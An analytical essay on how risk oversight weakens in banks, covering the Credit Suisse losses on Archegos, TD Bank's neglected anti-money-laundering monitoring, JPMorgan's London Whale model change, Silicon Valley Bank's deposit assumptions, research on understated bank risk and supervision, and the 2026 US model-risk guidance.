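Archegos Capital Management invested the private fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It was a client of Credit Suisse's Prime Services business, which financed bets on shares by hedge funds and similar investors. After Archegos defaulted in March 2021, the bank's board appointed four directors and a law firm to investigate. They conducted more than 80 interviews over three months and published Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The investigators worked for a board that shared responsibility for the bank, and knowing about the default may have made earlier warnings look clearer to them than they were at the time. But they also quoted emails written months before the default, so hindsight did not affect what those emails said.

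Archegos mostly used swaps. The bank paid Archegos any rise in the price of a share and collected any fall, and it usually bought the share itself to offset these payments. The bank risked a loss only if Archegos stopped paying while prices were falling. Archegos deposited initial margin to cover that risk. With a margin of 20%, the bank could sell the shares for up to 20% less without losing money.

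In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins, and the bank cut them from an average of 20% to 7.5%. Each margin was fixed in dollars, so it shrank as a percentage of the position whenever the shares rose. By September 2020 the average had fallen to 5.9%, partly because the bank had accepted even less on some trades.

Two measures of exposure to Archegos had limits. Potential exposure, a statistical model's estimate of what Archegos might owe in a default, at a 95% confidence level, had a limit of $20 million. Scenario exposure, the loss after margin if shares suddenly fell 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones, had a limit of $250 million. A risk team inside Prime Services dealt with the client and set margins, and an independent credit risk team set the limits.

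### Fewer people and less experience

Credit Suisse had been cutting costs for years. By the end of March 2021, 37 of the 94 managing directors who were in its Risk function in 2019 had left. The bank filled about 80% of the vacancies by promoting its own staff. Prime Services in the Americas lost 44% of its staff between 2015 and 2020, while senior managers still wanted more revenue.

In February 2020 the head of the Prime Services risk team died in an accident. The successor had spent 13 years in sales and marketing, had managed the Archegos account, and had never held a risk job.

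That team spread its attention thinly. The analyst who covered Archegos was responsible for about 100 clients, which at 140 working hours a month left less than an hour and a half a month for each. The analyst had covered 15 to 20 clients in an earlier post, but the increase came with a change of job in 2015, so it doesn't measure how much the team's workload grew.

### A measure that staff stopped believing

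In January 2020, Credit Suisse replaced the model it used to calculate potential exposure. For swaps, it used a simplified version until a full one was ready. Exposure figures rose for many clients, and some of the biggest adjustments came from bad data or calculation errors. Staff learned to respond to a high figure by investigating the model or disregarding the result. The credit analyst for Archegos called these investigations "frustratingly long".

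The full version, introduced in December 2020, was also volatile. Its figure for Archegos rose from about $32 million on January 6 to $721 million on January 27. On February 2, the bank's specialists confirmed that the calculation was correct, because Archegos's shares had risen sharply while its margin had not. By mid-February, even the retired model showed an exposure of $195 million, several times the limit.

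Staff were right to distrust the new model, but they worried about the wrong kind of error. The model's estimate fell almost to zero after Archegos deposited more margin in February, and was still only about $220,000 on March 5, three weeks before the default. Staff also had a measure they considered more useful, scenario exposure, which had been far over its limit since July.

### A year of breaches

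The bank responded to each limit breach, but its responses mostly changed the measure or the limit:

| Date | Measured risk | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure of $203 million | $20 million | Prime Services says it is comfortable with the margins |
| July 2020 | Scenario exposure of $828 million | $250 million | The risk teams discuss new margin rules but never introduce them |
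| August 2020 | Potential exposure of $528 million | $20 million | The credit team objects to more purchases at existing margins, then accepts a milder scenario |
| October 2020 | $799 million in another crash scenario at a UK subsidiary | $400 million | A temporary limit of $900 million |
| January 2021 | Potential exposure of $46 million and scenario exposure of $352 million | $20 million and $250 million | The credit team recommends higher limits of $50 million and $500 million |
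| February 2021 | Potential exposure of $529 million | $50 million | The bank asks for $750 million of margin and gets $500 million |

The milder scenario assumed falls of 20% and 30% instead of 30% and 45%. The head of the Prime Services risk team argued that it suited a client whose large-company shares the bank could sell quickly. Archegos was still at nearly twice its limit on September 1, and it stayed on the milder scenario until late February.

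The higher limits are harder to defend. The credit team recommended them in the same review in which it lowered Archegos's credit rating. The bank's guideline called for a potential exposure of no more than $10 million for a client with the new rating. A limit of $50 million was five times that, and just high enough to cover the $46 million Archegos had reached.

Archegos was one of many clients in breach. In October 2020 the bank's internal auditors looked at limit breaches across the investment bank's trading products. Clients had caused 180 of these through new trades or changes in collateral, and those had been open for 47 days on average. Market movements had caused another 824, which had been open for 100 days on average. With about a thousand open at once, a breach was no longer a sign that something unusual had happened. The auditors blamed the delays partly on the lack of a set timetable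 for fixing breaches.

Credit Suisse's traders repeatedly refused certain trades at the old margins, and Archegos moved $500 million of hard-to-sell shares elsewhere and added bets against the market. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* was therefore wrong to conclude from the August 2020 figures that the bank "did nothing", but the steps taken were much too small. The scenario figures assumed that all shares fell together, so betting against the whole market improved them without protecting the bank against a collapse in the few shares that Archegos owned.

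### A committee without a deadline

Credit Suisse had recently received a similar warning. In March 2020 another fund, Malachite, defaulted, and the bank lost $214 million. The bank's auditors found that staff had given too little attention to early signs of trouble, including limit breaches, and the bank set up a committee of senior managers to review risky clients.

The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, on September 29, 2020. It decided to "revisit the counterparty at a future meeting", but set no date for doing so and no deadline for ending the breaches. It next discussed Archegos more than five months later, on March 8, 2021. By then, the client's positions at the bank had grown to about $21 billion.

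This time the committee wanted Archegos moved within a couple of weeks to dynamic margining, in which the required deposit adjusts to the size and risk of the positions. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank was to ask for an extra $250 million. Prime Services had already sent Archegos a proposal that required about $1.3 billion, and the rules the bank applied to Archegos's ordinary share purchases would have required about $3 billion. None of the committee members could later remember where the $250 million figure came from, and the bank never collected the money.

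Archegos put off the discussion and cancelled three calls at the last minute. Between March 11 and 19, it also withdrew $2.4 billion of earlier gains that it had left at the bank. Credit Suisse had no right to keep that money, but it could have demanded more initial margin on three days' notice. Prime Services managers considered this a "nuclear" option that could end the relationship, and they never used it.

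In the week of March 22, shares of ViacomCBS, Archegos's biggest holding, fell sharply. On March 24, Credit Suisse calculated that it would have to ask Archegos for about $2.7 billion the next day, and Archegos replied that it couldn't pay. The bank lost about $5.5 billion on a client that had brought in about $16 million in 2020.

Other banks with the same client lost less. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion and Morgan Stanley about $1 billion, while Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. In October 2020, Archegos had told Credit Suisse that it was the only one of the firm's banks that neither adjusted margins on the swaps nor set them for the whole portfolio. Credit Suisse's investigators declined to estimate how much money earlier action would have saved. An extra $3 billion of margin would have covered more than half of the loss, if Archegos had been able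 and willing to pay it.

### Was it fatigue?

Some staff noticed the danger. In August 2020 the credit team told Prime Services that Archegos should not buy more at the existing margins. On September 3 the credit team's analyst for Archegos wrote to a supervisor that everyone on the Prime Services risk team whom he would "trust to have a backbone" had left. The supervisor agreed that the risk team wasn't doing enough. In February 2021 the director of the credit team's hedge fund group wanted another $1 billion of margin. The head of the Prime Services risk team replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business".

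Both people in that exchange saw the same breach but disagreed about whether to risk losing the client, so fatigue is a poor explanation. More attentive staff would not have settled the disagreement; someone with the power to overrule Prime Services would have had to do so.

Fatigue explains the reaction to potential exposure much better. After a year of doubtful figures, staff had learned to assume that a high figure probably meant a problem with the model, and they kept assuming this after the figures had become a real warning.

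The senior managers' inaction is harder to explain. The two heads of Prime Services received a weekly report on Archegos and a few other risky clients from November 2019 onwards, yet both said they were not particularly familiar with Archegos before it defaulted. Each also believed that supervising such clients was not his job. Archegos appeared in the papers for risk committees 45 times in 2020 and 2021, usually in a long list of clients with data four to six weeks old, and the minutes of only eight meetings mention it. It looks like the managers received more warnings than they could absorb, but managers under investigation also have good reason to say that they never noticed.

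One message suggests how easily a warning can get lost. On February 18 the Prime Services analyst told the head of the team that other banks held the same shares for Archegos, so in a crisis they would all try to sell at once. The analyst also urged the bank to collect more margin soon. The head replied only about the margin and later said he had not focused on the rest.

Habit may also have made the bank less willing to act. Archegos had met every margin call, even when markets fell sharply in March 2020, and staff cited this record when they asked for a higher limit that October. A year of breaches without a loss seemed to confirm that the client was safe. This was weak evidence, because a client whose shares are rising can easily pay, and the bank needed to know what would happen when the shares fell. Habit and the wish to keep the client would both have discouraged action, so nobody can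 say how much each contributed.

### What the bank changed afterwards

The technology for dynamic margining had been ready since September 2020, but only four clients had moved to it before Archegos defaulted. In the 90 days or so after the default, the bank moved 195 clients. The main obstacle had evidently been the low priority managers gave the work, although clients were probably also easier to persuade after a loss of that size.

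Credit Suisse also began to require a second person to review every limit breach. It planned to report breaches of potential exposure limits above $10 million to its executive board if staff had not fixed them within five days, and then to the board's risk committee. It disciplined 23 people, nine of whom lost their jobs, and recognized some risk staff who had raised concerns.

The authorities took more than two years to finish their own cases. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, found in *Archegos* (2023) that Credit Suisse had seriously and systematically violated financial market law. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) set a penalty of £124.4 million. A settlement discount reduced it to £87 million, and the bank agreed to pay another $269 million to the Federal Reserve, as Goodman reported in *Record £87m fine handed to Credit Suisse* (2023).

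UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023, which left little time to see whether the new rules worked there. A five-day deadline is a sensible response to inaction because it takes the decision away from people who are afraid of losing a client. But it depends on first reducing the number of false or trivial breaches. If a thousand were still open at once, the executive board would soon have the same problem as the analysts.

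## How budgets and business pressure weaken the checks

Oversight can weaken because of managers' decisions, not only because reviewers get tired. Some managers hold a compliance budget flat while the bank grows. Those who want fewer warnings can stop updating the system that produces them, replace a model soon after it produces an unwelcome risk estimate, or keep the model and change its assumptions. TD Bank, JPMorgan Chase and Silicon Valley Bank are well-documented examples.

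### TD Bank's monitoring system

TD Bank, the US business of a Canadian group, is the tenth largest bank in the United States, with over 10 million customers. Its software for detecting money laundering checked transactions against about 40 rules, called scenarios. A scenario might raise an alert when transfers from one account exceed a set total within five days.

From 2014 to late 2022, the bank added no new scenarios, removed at least nine, and made no substantive changes to the thresholds of existing ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), a criminal charge against the bank's parent company.

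The bank also left most transactions out of the system. After about 2011 it did not monitor domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearing house, most cheques, or transfers between its own accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024, this left out 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, or 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value. These figures imply that the monitored transactions were larger on average, at about $5,000 compared with about $1,250 for the unmonitored ones. But the bank had not systematically reviewed its decision to exclude the rest since 2008.

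Senior executives at the bank expected every department's budget to stay the same from year to year, which they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US money-laundering controls in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In August 2019, executives planning the next year's budget postponed several monitoring projects as "opportunities to reduce expenses". The bank never finished two of them, one that would have made it easier to develop new scenarios and another that would have added manual checks.

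The bank's treatment of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a monitoring system can formally include a product but miss nearly all of its activity. The bank introduced Zelle in April 2017 but did not screen any Zelle payments until March 2020. That August it added them to two scenarios for wire transfers, which flagged personal accounts with more than $10,000 of deposits or $9,000 of transfers in five days. Personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so they would have had to use almost all of that limit within five days to trigger an alert. The bank nevertheless told OCC examiners in 2021 that it was using scenarios to monitor Zelle. Individual customers sent more than $75 billion through the service.

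### Warnings without a budget

TD Bank received repeated warnings. In 2013 it paid $37.5 million for missing a fraud, and the OCC told it to set up procedures for developing new scenarios. Its internal auditors found in 2020 that it still had no such procedures, and the finding was still open a year later. Three outside consultants reported weaknesses between 2018 and 2021. Employees repeatedly proposed scenarios for the unmonitored payments, but managers turned them down.

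In 2015 the OCC instructed the bank to monitor high-risk customers more closely. The bank started this work in 2016, stopped that October for lack of resources, resumed briefly, and stopped again in 2017, partly because of the cost. It told examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the new monitoring scenarios were in development, but it never introduced them.

By the beginning of 2018, TD had also effectively stopped checking transactions just below its thresholds, which could have shown what the thresholds missed. Through 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios this way. Another US bank reached a settlement with the Justice Department in 2018 partly because it had stopped the same kind of testing. A TD executive nonetheless assured an internal committee that TD did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold.

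The head of the anti-money-laundering programme partly blamed old technology, and a consultant did find in 2021 that technical barriers made it hard to add scenarios. But the bank did not set up effective manual checks in the meantime, and almost all of the few changes it made reduced the number of alerts. For transactions with high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that would not increase false positives.

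Freezing the system did not solve the overload. One consultant found that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff couldn't concentrate on the riskiest customers. Better settings might have reduced the workload and caught more crime, but updating them required funding.

Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank, and five employees helped one of them. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, among other crimes, and agreed to pay $1.8 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, found that the bank had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion, and imposed a $1.3 billion penalty and four years of independent monitoring.

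The TD case shows what happens when nobody pays for upkeep. TD's scenarios were rules that people had written, so the case can't show how quickly a learned model loses accuracy, but much of the upkeep is the same for both. Someone has to decide which data the system receives, test whether its thresholds miss real cases, and extend it to new products. Neglect may be harder to spot in a learned model. Anyone who knew Zelle's limits could see that a $9,000 threshold made no sense, but a similar mismatch could be hidden among thousands of estimated parameters.

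The distinction now matters to TD because the bank has since added machine learning to its transaction monitoring, as an executive said in PYMNTS's *TD Bank Scales AI to Fix AML Program*. TD also reports that in 2025 it introduced a new monitoring platform with more scenarios. The new models will need regular upkeep too.

### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

JPMorgan Chase replaced a model while its readings were too high. In 2012 the London branch of the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. One trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale. A Senate subcommittee and a task force of the bank's managers each published an investigation in early 2013.

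Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, citing the Senate findings, reported that the London office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012. One limit capped value-at-risk, the daily loss that the office should rarely exceed. In January the Chief Investment Office exceeded its $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over a separate $125 million limit. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million.

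At the end of January, the office switched to a new model, and its value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million even though the traders had not reduced their positions. The portfolio roughly tripled in size during the first quarter.

The traders had a legitimate reason to want a new model. They thought the old one overstated their risk, and work on a replacement had begun in 2011, before the January breaches. But the task force found some evidence that pressure from the breaches had rushed the reviewers, who may have become more willing to overlook flaws. The developer had never built a value-at-risk model, and the new model ran on spreadsheets that required staff to copy data from one to another by hand.

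Because of a simple mistake, one of the spreadsheets measured changes in rates by dividing them by the sum of the old and new rates instead of the average. If a rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%, the correct calculation gives a change of about 9.5%, while the spreadsheet's gives about 4.8%. Since the sum is twice the average, the mistake halved every change it affected and made the market look calmer than it was. It affected only some of the inputs, so it may not account for the whole fall in value-at-risk.

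In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average first-quarter value-at-risk as $129 million, up from the $67 million it had published in April.

Value-at-risk describes a bad day in a normal market, so even a correct figure would not have predicted the $6 billion these traders lost over months on positions too large to sell quickly. The old model was still useful because it had showed the office over its limit in January, when the portfolio was much smaller. With the new model, managers no longer had to choose between reducing the positions and openly approving a higher limit.

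According to Mother Jones, managers also pressed the traders to change how they calculated their losses to understate them by about $660 million over several months.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank kept its model but changed an assumption in it. The bank served technology companies and their investors, and its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as those customers deposited large sums. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

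The bank measured this danger partly by the economic value of equity, which is the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities. This measure depends on duration, roughly the percentage by which something falls in value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits also have a duration, because money that customers leave in accounts paying little interest saves the bank more as rates rise, offsetting part of the loss on bonds. The bank has to guess how long customers will stay.

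Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion with a duration of 4 years, and deposits of $92 billion. Its equity is $8 billion, and it has set a limit of 20% on how much of this it may lose if rates rise by one point.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Gain from deposits | Loss of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $4.0 billion | $1.84 billion | $2.16 billion, or 27% |
| 3 years | $4.0 billion | $2.76 billion | $1.24 billion, or 15.5% |

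Assuming one extra year of duration moves the bank from clearly breaching the limit to comfortably passing, even though its bonds and deposits haven't changed.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022, when managers lengthened the assumed duration of deposits. The bank had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its failure. According to a more detailed chapter of the review, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the change reduced the measured risk, but "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet".

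The managers had a study, done partly by an outside consultant, to support the change. Deposit duration is also hard to estimate, especially after years of very low rates. But the Federal Reserve considered the new assumption unsubstantiated. Many of the deposits were new, so the bank had little history to use, and its customers were unlike those of other banks. Rates were also rising fast, which shortens duration because depositors move their money sooner. The bank did no back-testing that might have settled the question.

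The measure breached its limits again because customers moved money out of accounts that paid no interest and the duration of the bonds lengthened. Meanwhile the bank was removing hedges that would have protected its income against rising rates. Managers were more worried about a recession in which rates would fall, and the bond market gave them some reason to be. Their pay also depended on short-term earnings and share returns, but not on any measure of risk.

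The bank made a similar change to its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank could meet withdrawals in a crisis. After repeatedly failing its own version of the test from July 2022, it began to arrange more funding but also switched to milder assumptions, much as Credit Suisse had moved Archegos to a milder scenario. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on March 10, the day regulators closed it.

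The new duration assumption probably did not cause the failure. Managers had not reduced the risk after years of breaches under the old assumption, so a few more months of breaches might not have changed anything. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did. The bank's risk staff acted more as partners of the business than as effective challengers.

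### Default estimates at German banks

Three notorious cases can't show how often banks understate risk, or whether they do it when nothing goes wrong. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) looked for signs of understated risk in the German central bank's loan records up to 2012.

In 2007 Germany began to let banks use their own default estimates to calculate their capital requirements. Only the largest banks did so, because the required systems were expensive. They moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved each model. For several years, a lower default estimate therefore reduced a bank's capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others.

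Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of these banks. One has already moved its loan to the new rules, and the other is waiting for approval. Both estimate the chance that the manufacturer will default within a year, so their estimates should be about the same. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements. For a typical company, with an estimated default chance of 0.38%, a gap of that size changes the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

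They also compared the estimates with actual defaults. If the banks had used the true default rates for all loans under the new rules, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more. *The limits of model-based regulation*, an earlier working paper by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, found that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low on average. Estimates that had no effect on capital did not have the same bias.

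Low estimates can have innocent causes, and the study tested several:

| Innocent explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The loans under the new rules went to different companies | Compare estimates for the same company in the same year | The gap remains |
| Some banks are more optimistic than others | Adjust for each bank in each year | The gap remains |
| The recession surprised everybody | Look at each year to 2012, including the recovery | The gap appears in every year |
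| The banks did not know that these loans were risky | Compare interest rates | The banks charged similar or higher rates on them |
| The banks happened to move the wrong loans first | Look only at loans under the new rules, and compare banks with more or less to gain | The estimates were furthest below actual defaults where the banks had most to gain |

The interest rates are the most damaging evidence, because a bank that charges a company more has presumably noticed that the company is risky, whatever the bank's default model shows. The test of who gained is also persuasive, because banks short of capital reported lower estimates than other banks did for the same company in the same period.

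When a bank moved an existing loan to the new rules, its default estimate did not change significantly, so banks were not simply lowering their old estimates once they had a financial reason to. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell further short of actual defaults than those for loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues think the new rules changed how banks behaved, which made the models less reliable. For example, a loan officer might stop looking for bad news that would raise a borrower's default estimate, even if nobody at the bank had decided to falsify a model.

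The study therefore provides strong evidence that capital rules influenced the estimates, and weaker evidence of deliberate manipulation. It provides little evidence about whether oversight decays, because the bias was present from the early years of the new rules. But supervisors had approved all of these models, and the bias persisted until the data ended.

### Trading risk when capital is short

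Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng reached a similar conclusion about trading in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). They counted how often banks' trading losses exceeded their reported value-at-risk. In the quarter after a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded this figure much more often, which suggests that the bank had started to underreport its risk. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading operations and during periods of stress across the financial system.

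A turbulent market could produce the same pattern without any dishonesty, because it can both reduce a bank's capital and cause losses that no model predicted. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used the Basel capital penalty for repeated excesses. The penalty rises in steps, so the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly at certain numbers of past excesses, while there is no reason for market conditions to change at the same points. They found that under-reporting followed the incentive, which is better evidence than a simple correlation, although it doesn't show who inside a bank lowered the figures, or how.

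### Tests of a suspicious model change

A model change that follows a limit breach can be honest. A breach often leads staff to examine a model properly for the first time, and they may find a real error, as Credit Suisse's staff did in many cases. The date when work on the change began is also inconclusive, since JPMorgan started on its new model before the January breaches and the approval still went wrong.

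A risk limit is meaningful only for the model the bank used to set it. If a new model halves every risk estimate, an unchanged limit permits positions twice as large. In January 2012 JPMorgan's investment office was at $132 million against a limit of $95 million, or 39% over. Had the bank halved the limit along with the estimate, the office would still have been 39% over, at $66 million against $47.5 million. A bank that believes the old model was too cautious and that larger positions are safe should have to argue for a higher limit before people who can refuse it.

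Running both models for a few months makes that argument easier to judge. If their results differ only for the portfolio that was in breach, somebody should explain why. For trading models, daily results also provide a quick test. Suppose a new model reports half the true value-at-risk, and daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution. Losses will then exceed the reported figure on about 12% of days instead of the intended 1%. Over 20 trading days, the chance of two or more such losses is 72% with the faulty model and less than 2% with an accurate one. An outsider could therefore have good evidence of the fault within weeks.

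Assumptions about deposits or defaults take much longer to test. An outsider can instead calculate how much an assumption must change before the breach disappears. For the example bank with $92 billion of deposits, the assumed duration must be at least 2.6 years. The bank should show why its customers will stay that long, using evidence from a period when rates were rising. If that evidence supports any duration from one to four years, the bank has no basis for reporting a pass.

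A supervisor or auditor can also look at all of a bank's changes together. If the bank is correcting honest errors, some of the changes should raise measured risk, unless its models were too cautious to begin with. TD Bank removed at least nine scenarios and added none, and hardly any of its other changes increased the number of alerts. Each removal may have had a plausible reason, and none would have revealed this pattern on its own.

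Investors and depositors have far less information, because banks rarely publish changes to their models. JPMorgan did not mention its new model when it published the lower value-at-risk in April 2012. Silicon Valley Bank had reported its economic value of equity to investors for a decade. Bloomberg Law's *SVB's 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* found that the bank left the measure out of its last annual report, published two weeks before it failed. The bank gave no reason for the omission in that annual report.

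## Outside supervision and how it changes over time

A supervisor can see when a bank changes its models, but investors can't. Its examiners can read the validation reports, ask why a risk estimate has halved, and compare the answer with what other banks do. Their pay doesn't depend on the bank's lending, and the head of a business line can't overrule them. When they find a weakness, they can send the bank a formal finding with a deadline. If the bank does nothing, the supervisor can restrict the model, raise the capital requirement or impose a penalty.

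These powers only help if somebody uses them. TD Bank told OCC examiners three years in a row that new monitoring for high-risk customers was in development, but never introduced it. The limited time examiners can give a bank also depends on how many examiners there are, which other banks are in trouble, and what the agency's leaders consider important.

### Banks that get more attention

Supervisors spend most of their time on banks that are large, complex or risky, so a simple comparison would make it look as if supervision caused risk. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using size rankings within Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve supervises banks' parent companies through twelve regional Reserve Banks, each with its own staff, and each tends to concentrate on the largest companies in its district.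 If two similar banks each have $20 billion in assets, but one is the third largest in its district and the other is the twelfth largest in another, the first will get more attention for a reason that has little to do with its condition.

Supervisors' time records showed that the five largest companies in a district received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than companies of similar size outside the top five, according to an earlier version of the study described in Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog. Hirtle and colleagues then matched the two groups and compared their results. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans, were less volatile and suffered less in industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

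Shareholders may still have earned less in exchange for the extra safety. In a later summary of the research, Hirtle and the other two economists reported that the banks' shares were less risky but had correspondingly lower returns.

A bank that is large for its district may differ in ways that matching can't remove. For example, local newspapers and politicians may watch it more closely. The study also measured only how many hours examiners spent, so it can't show whether any of the extra time went into checking models.

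Rezende and Wu, in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2014), compared banks just above and just below a size threshold that affects how often US banks are examined. The law normally requires an on-site examination every 12 months but allows 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Banks near the threshold are otherwise much alike, so a difference in their results probably comes from the examinations. Rezende and Wu found that more frequent examinations made banks more profitable, mainly by reducing loan losses and late payments. This result applies to small, healthy banks near the threshold and may not hold for a very large bank with examiners on site all year.

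The finding is relevant to a September interim rule included in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026). The rule, "Expanded Examination Cycle Eligibility", appears to let more banks go 18 months between examinations.

Both studies are consistent with the evidence from the thrifts whose supervisors quit rather than move from Little Rock to Dallas. Three studies with quite different designs therefore suggest that supervision reduces risky lending or the losses from it, though none of them counted faults in models.

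### What strictness costs in a crisis

Strict supervision can also reduce lending when borrowers most need it. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) studied US banks during the financial crisis that began in 2007. Many banks alternate between state and federal examiners, and the federal ones are usually tougher. The type of examiner due to visit when the crisis began was therefore close to random. At the end of 2007, banks expecting a federal visit looked almost the same as banks expecting a state one.

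Each figure is the estimated effect of being under strict supervision early in the crisis:

| Outcome | Effect of strict supervision | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bank failed | +3.2 percentage points | 3.4% |
| Time until a failing bank closed | About 14 months shorter | About 32 months |
| Cost of a failure to the deposit insurance fund | 9 percentage points of assets lower | 22% of assets |
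| Growth in total loans, 2008 to 2013 | 5.8 percentage points lower | 14% |
| Growth in business loans, 2008 to 2013 | 6.5 percentage points lower | 2.7% |

Strict examiners made banks admit more losses, which made failures happen sooner and cost less. The cost estimate is less certain than the others because only 116 of the banks failed. Correia and colleagues also note that failures may have cost less partly because strict supervisors closed banks that were in better condition. Some of the reduction in lending was harmless, since weak banks often hide bad loans by continuing to lend to customers who can't repay. But business lending and the number of branches also fell, which suggests that sound borrowers lost credit too.

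### Why supervisors often react late

US examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. Correia and colleagues tested how well these ratings ranked banks by their risk of failure, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For failures within the next year, the ratings scored 0.96 and the banks' published accounts scored 0.94. For failures four to five years ahead, the ratings fell to 0.66, while the accounts still scored 0.78. Rapid loan growth was an especially useful early sign of failure, but examiners gave it too little weight in their ratings.

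Supervisors are therefore good at recognizing a bank that is already in trouble, and they examine such banks more often in their final year. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it leaves less time for neighbouring banks. Reviewing a model that nobody has revised for several years is easy to put off while another bank is failing.

Political priorities also change. The 2011 guidance on models came soon after a financial crisis in which many models failed. Later that decade, Congress and the agencies relaxed supervision of mid-sized banks. When the Federal Reserve reviewed Silicon Valley Bank's failure, it partly blamed this change for its supervisors' less assertive approach to the bank.

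US supervisors are cutting back again. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the Board's supervision and regulation division would shrink by about 30% by the end of 2026, from nearly 500 people to about 350. The Board's staff write the policies and check that the regional Reserve Banks apply them consistently, and the cut affects this work more than examinations. Most examiners work for the Reserve Banks, so the number of examinations won't necessarily fall by 30%.

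Examiners also face new limits on what they may criticize. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a rule on when examiners can send a bank a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that requires the bank to fix a weakness. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, wants examiners to prioritize material financial risks and substantive breaches of law over "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". The OCC has also proposed handling technical breaches without such a finding.

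Fewer findings could improve oversight. Credit Suisse had about a thousand limit breaches open at once, and the serious ones were hard to pick out. A bank with a hundred minor findings may have the same trouble. But an overdue validation, or a missing record of why the modellers left out a variable, looks like a mere process problem until the model fails. Examiners who wait for a material financial risk will often act only after the bank has lost money. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap the new limits on examiners, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

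### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk with a shorter document, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and its examiners' handbook on models. The table draws on the Federal Reserve's text and on a comparison by a law firm, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026):

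| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All sizes, but most relevant above $1 billion in assets | Most relevant above $30 billion |
| Definition of a model | Any method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | Only complex methods, and "mathematical" is gone |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Varies with the model's purpose, changes and data |
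| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour matters more than the organization chart |
| Overrides by staff | A detailed part of monitoring | No detailed discussion |

Much of the old framework remains. Validation still has the same three parts, and the agencies still call for effective challenge. Banks with $30 billion or less in assets may still need the guidance if they rely on many complex models or do unusual business.

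The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as ordinary spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A spreadsheet that estimates value-at-risk, like JPMorgan's in 2012, would presumably still count, but TD Bank's scenarios for detecting money laundering might not, because they were fixed rules written by people. The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on models used against money laundering without replacing it, although the law still requires banks to monitor transactions.

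The guidance asks banks to sort their models by materiality, which depends on how much business a model affects and what the bank uses it for. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it material.

A bank may still use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent, but the new guidance drops the OCC handbook's condition that the bank set a date for finishing validation. The consultancy CRA still advises banks to set a deadline in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

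### What happens if a bank ignores it

The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but in a footnote they kept their power to act against breaches of law and "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, which is more accurate given the footnote.

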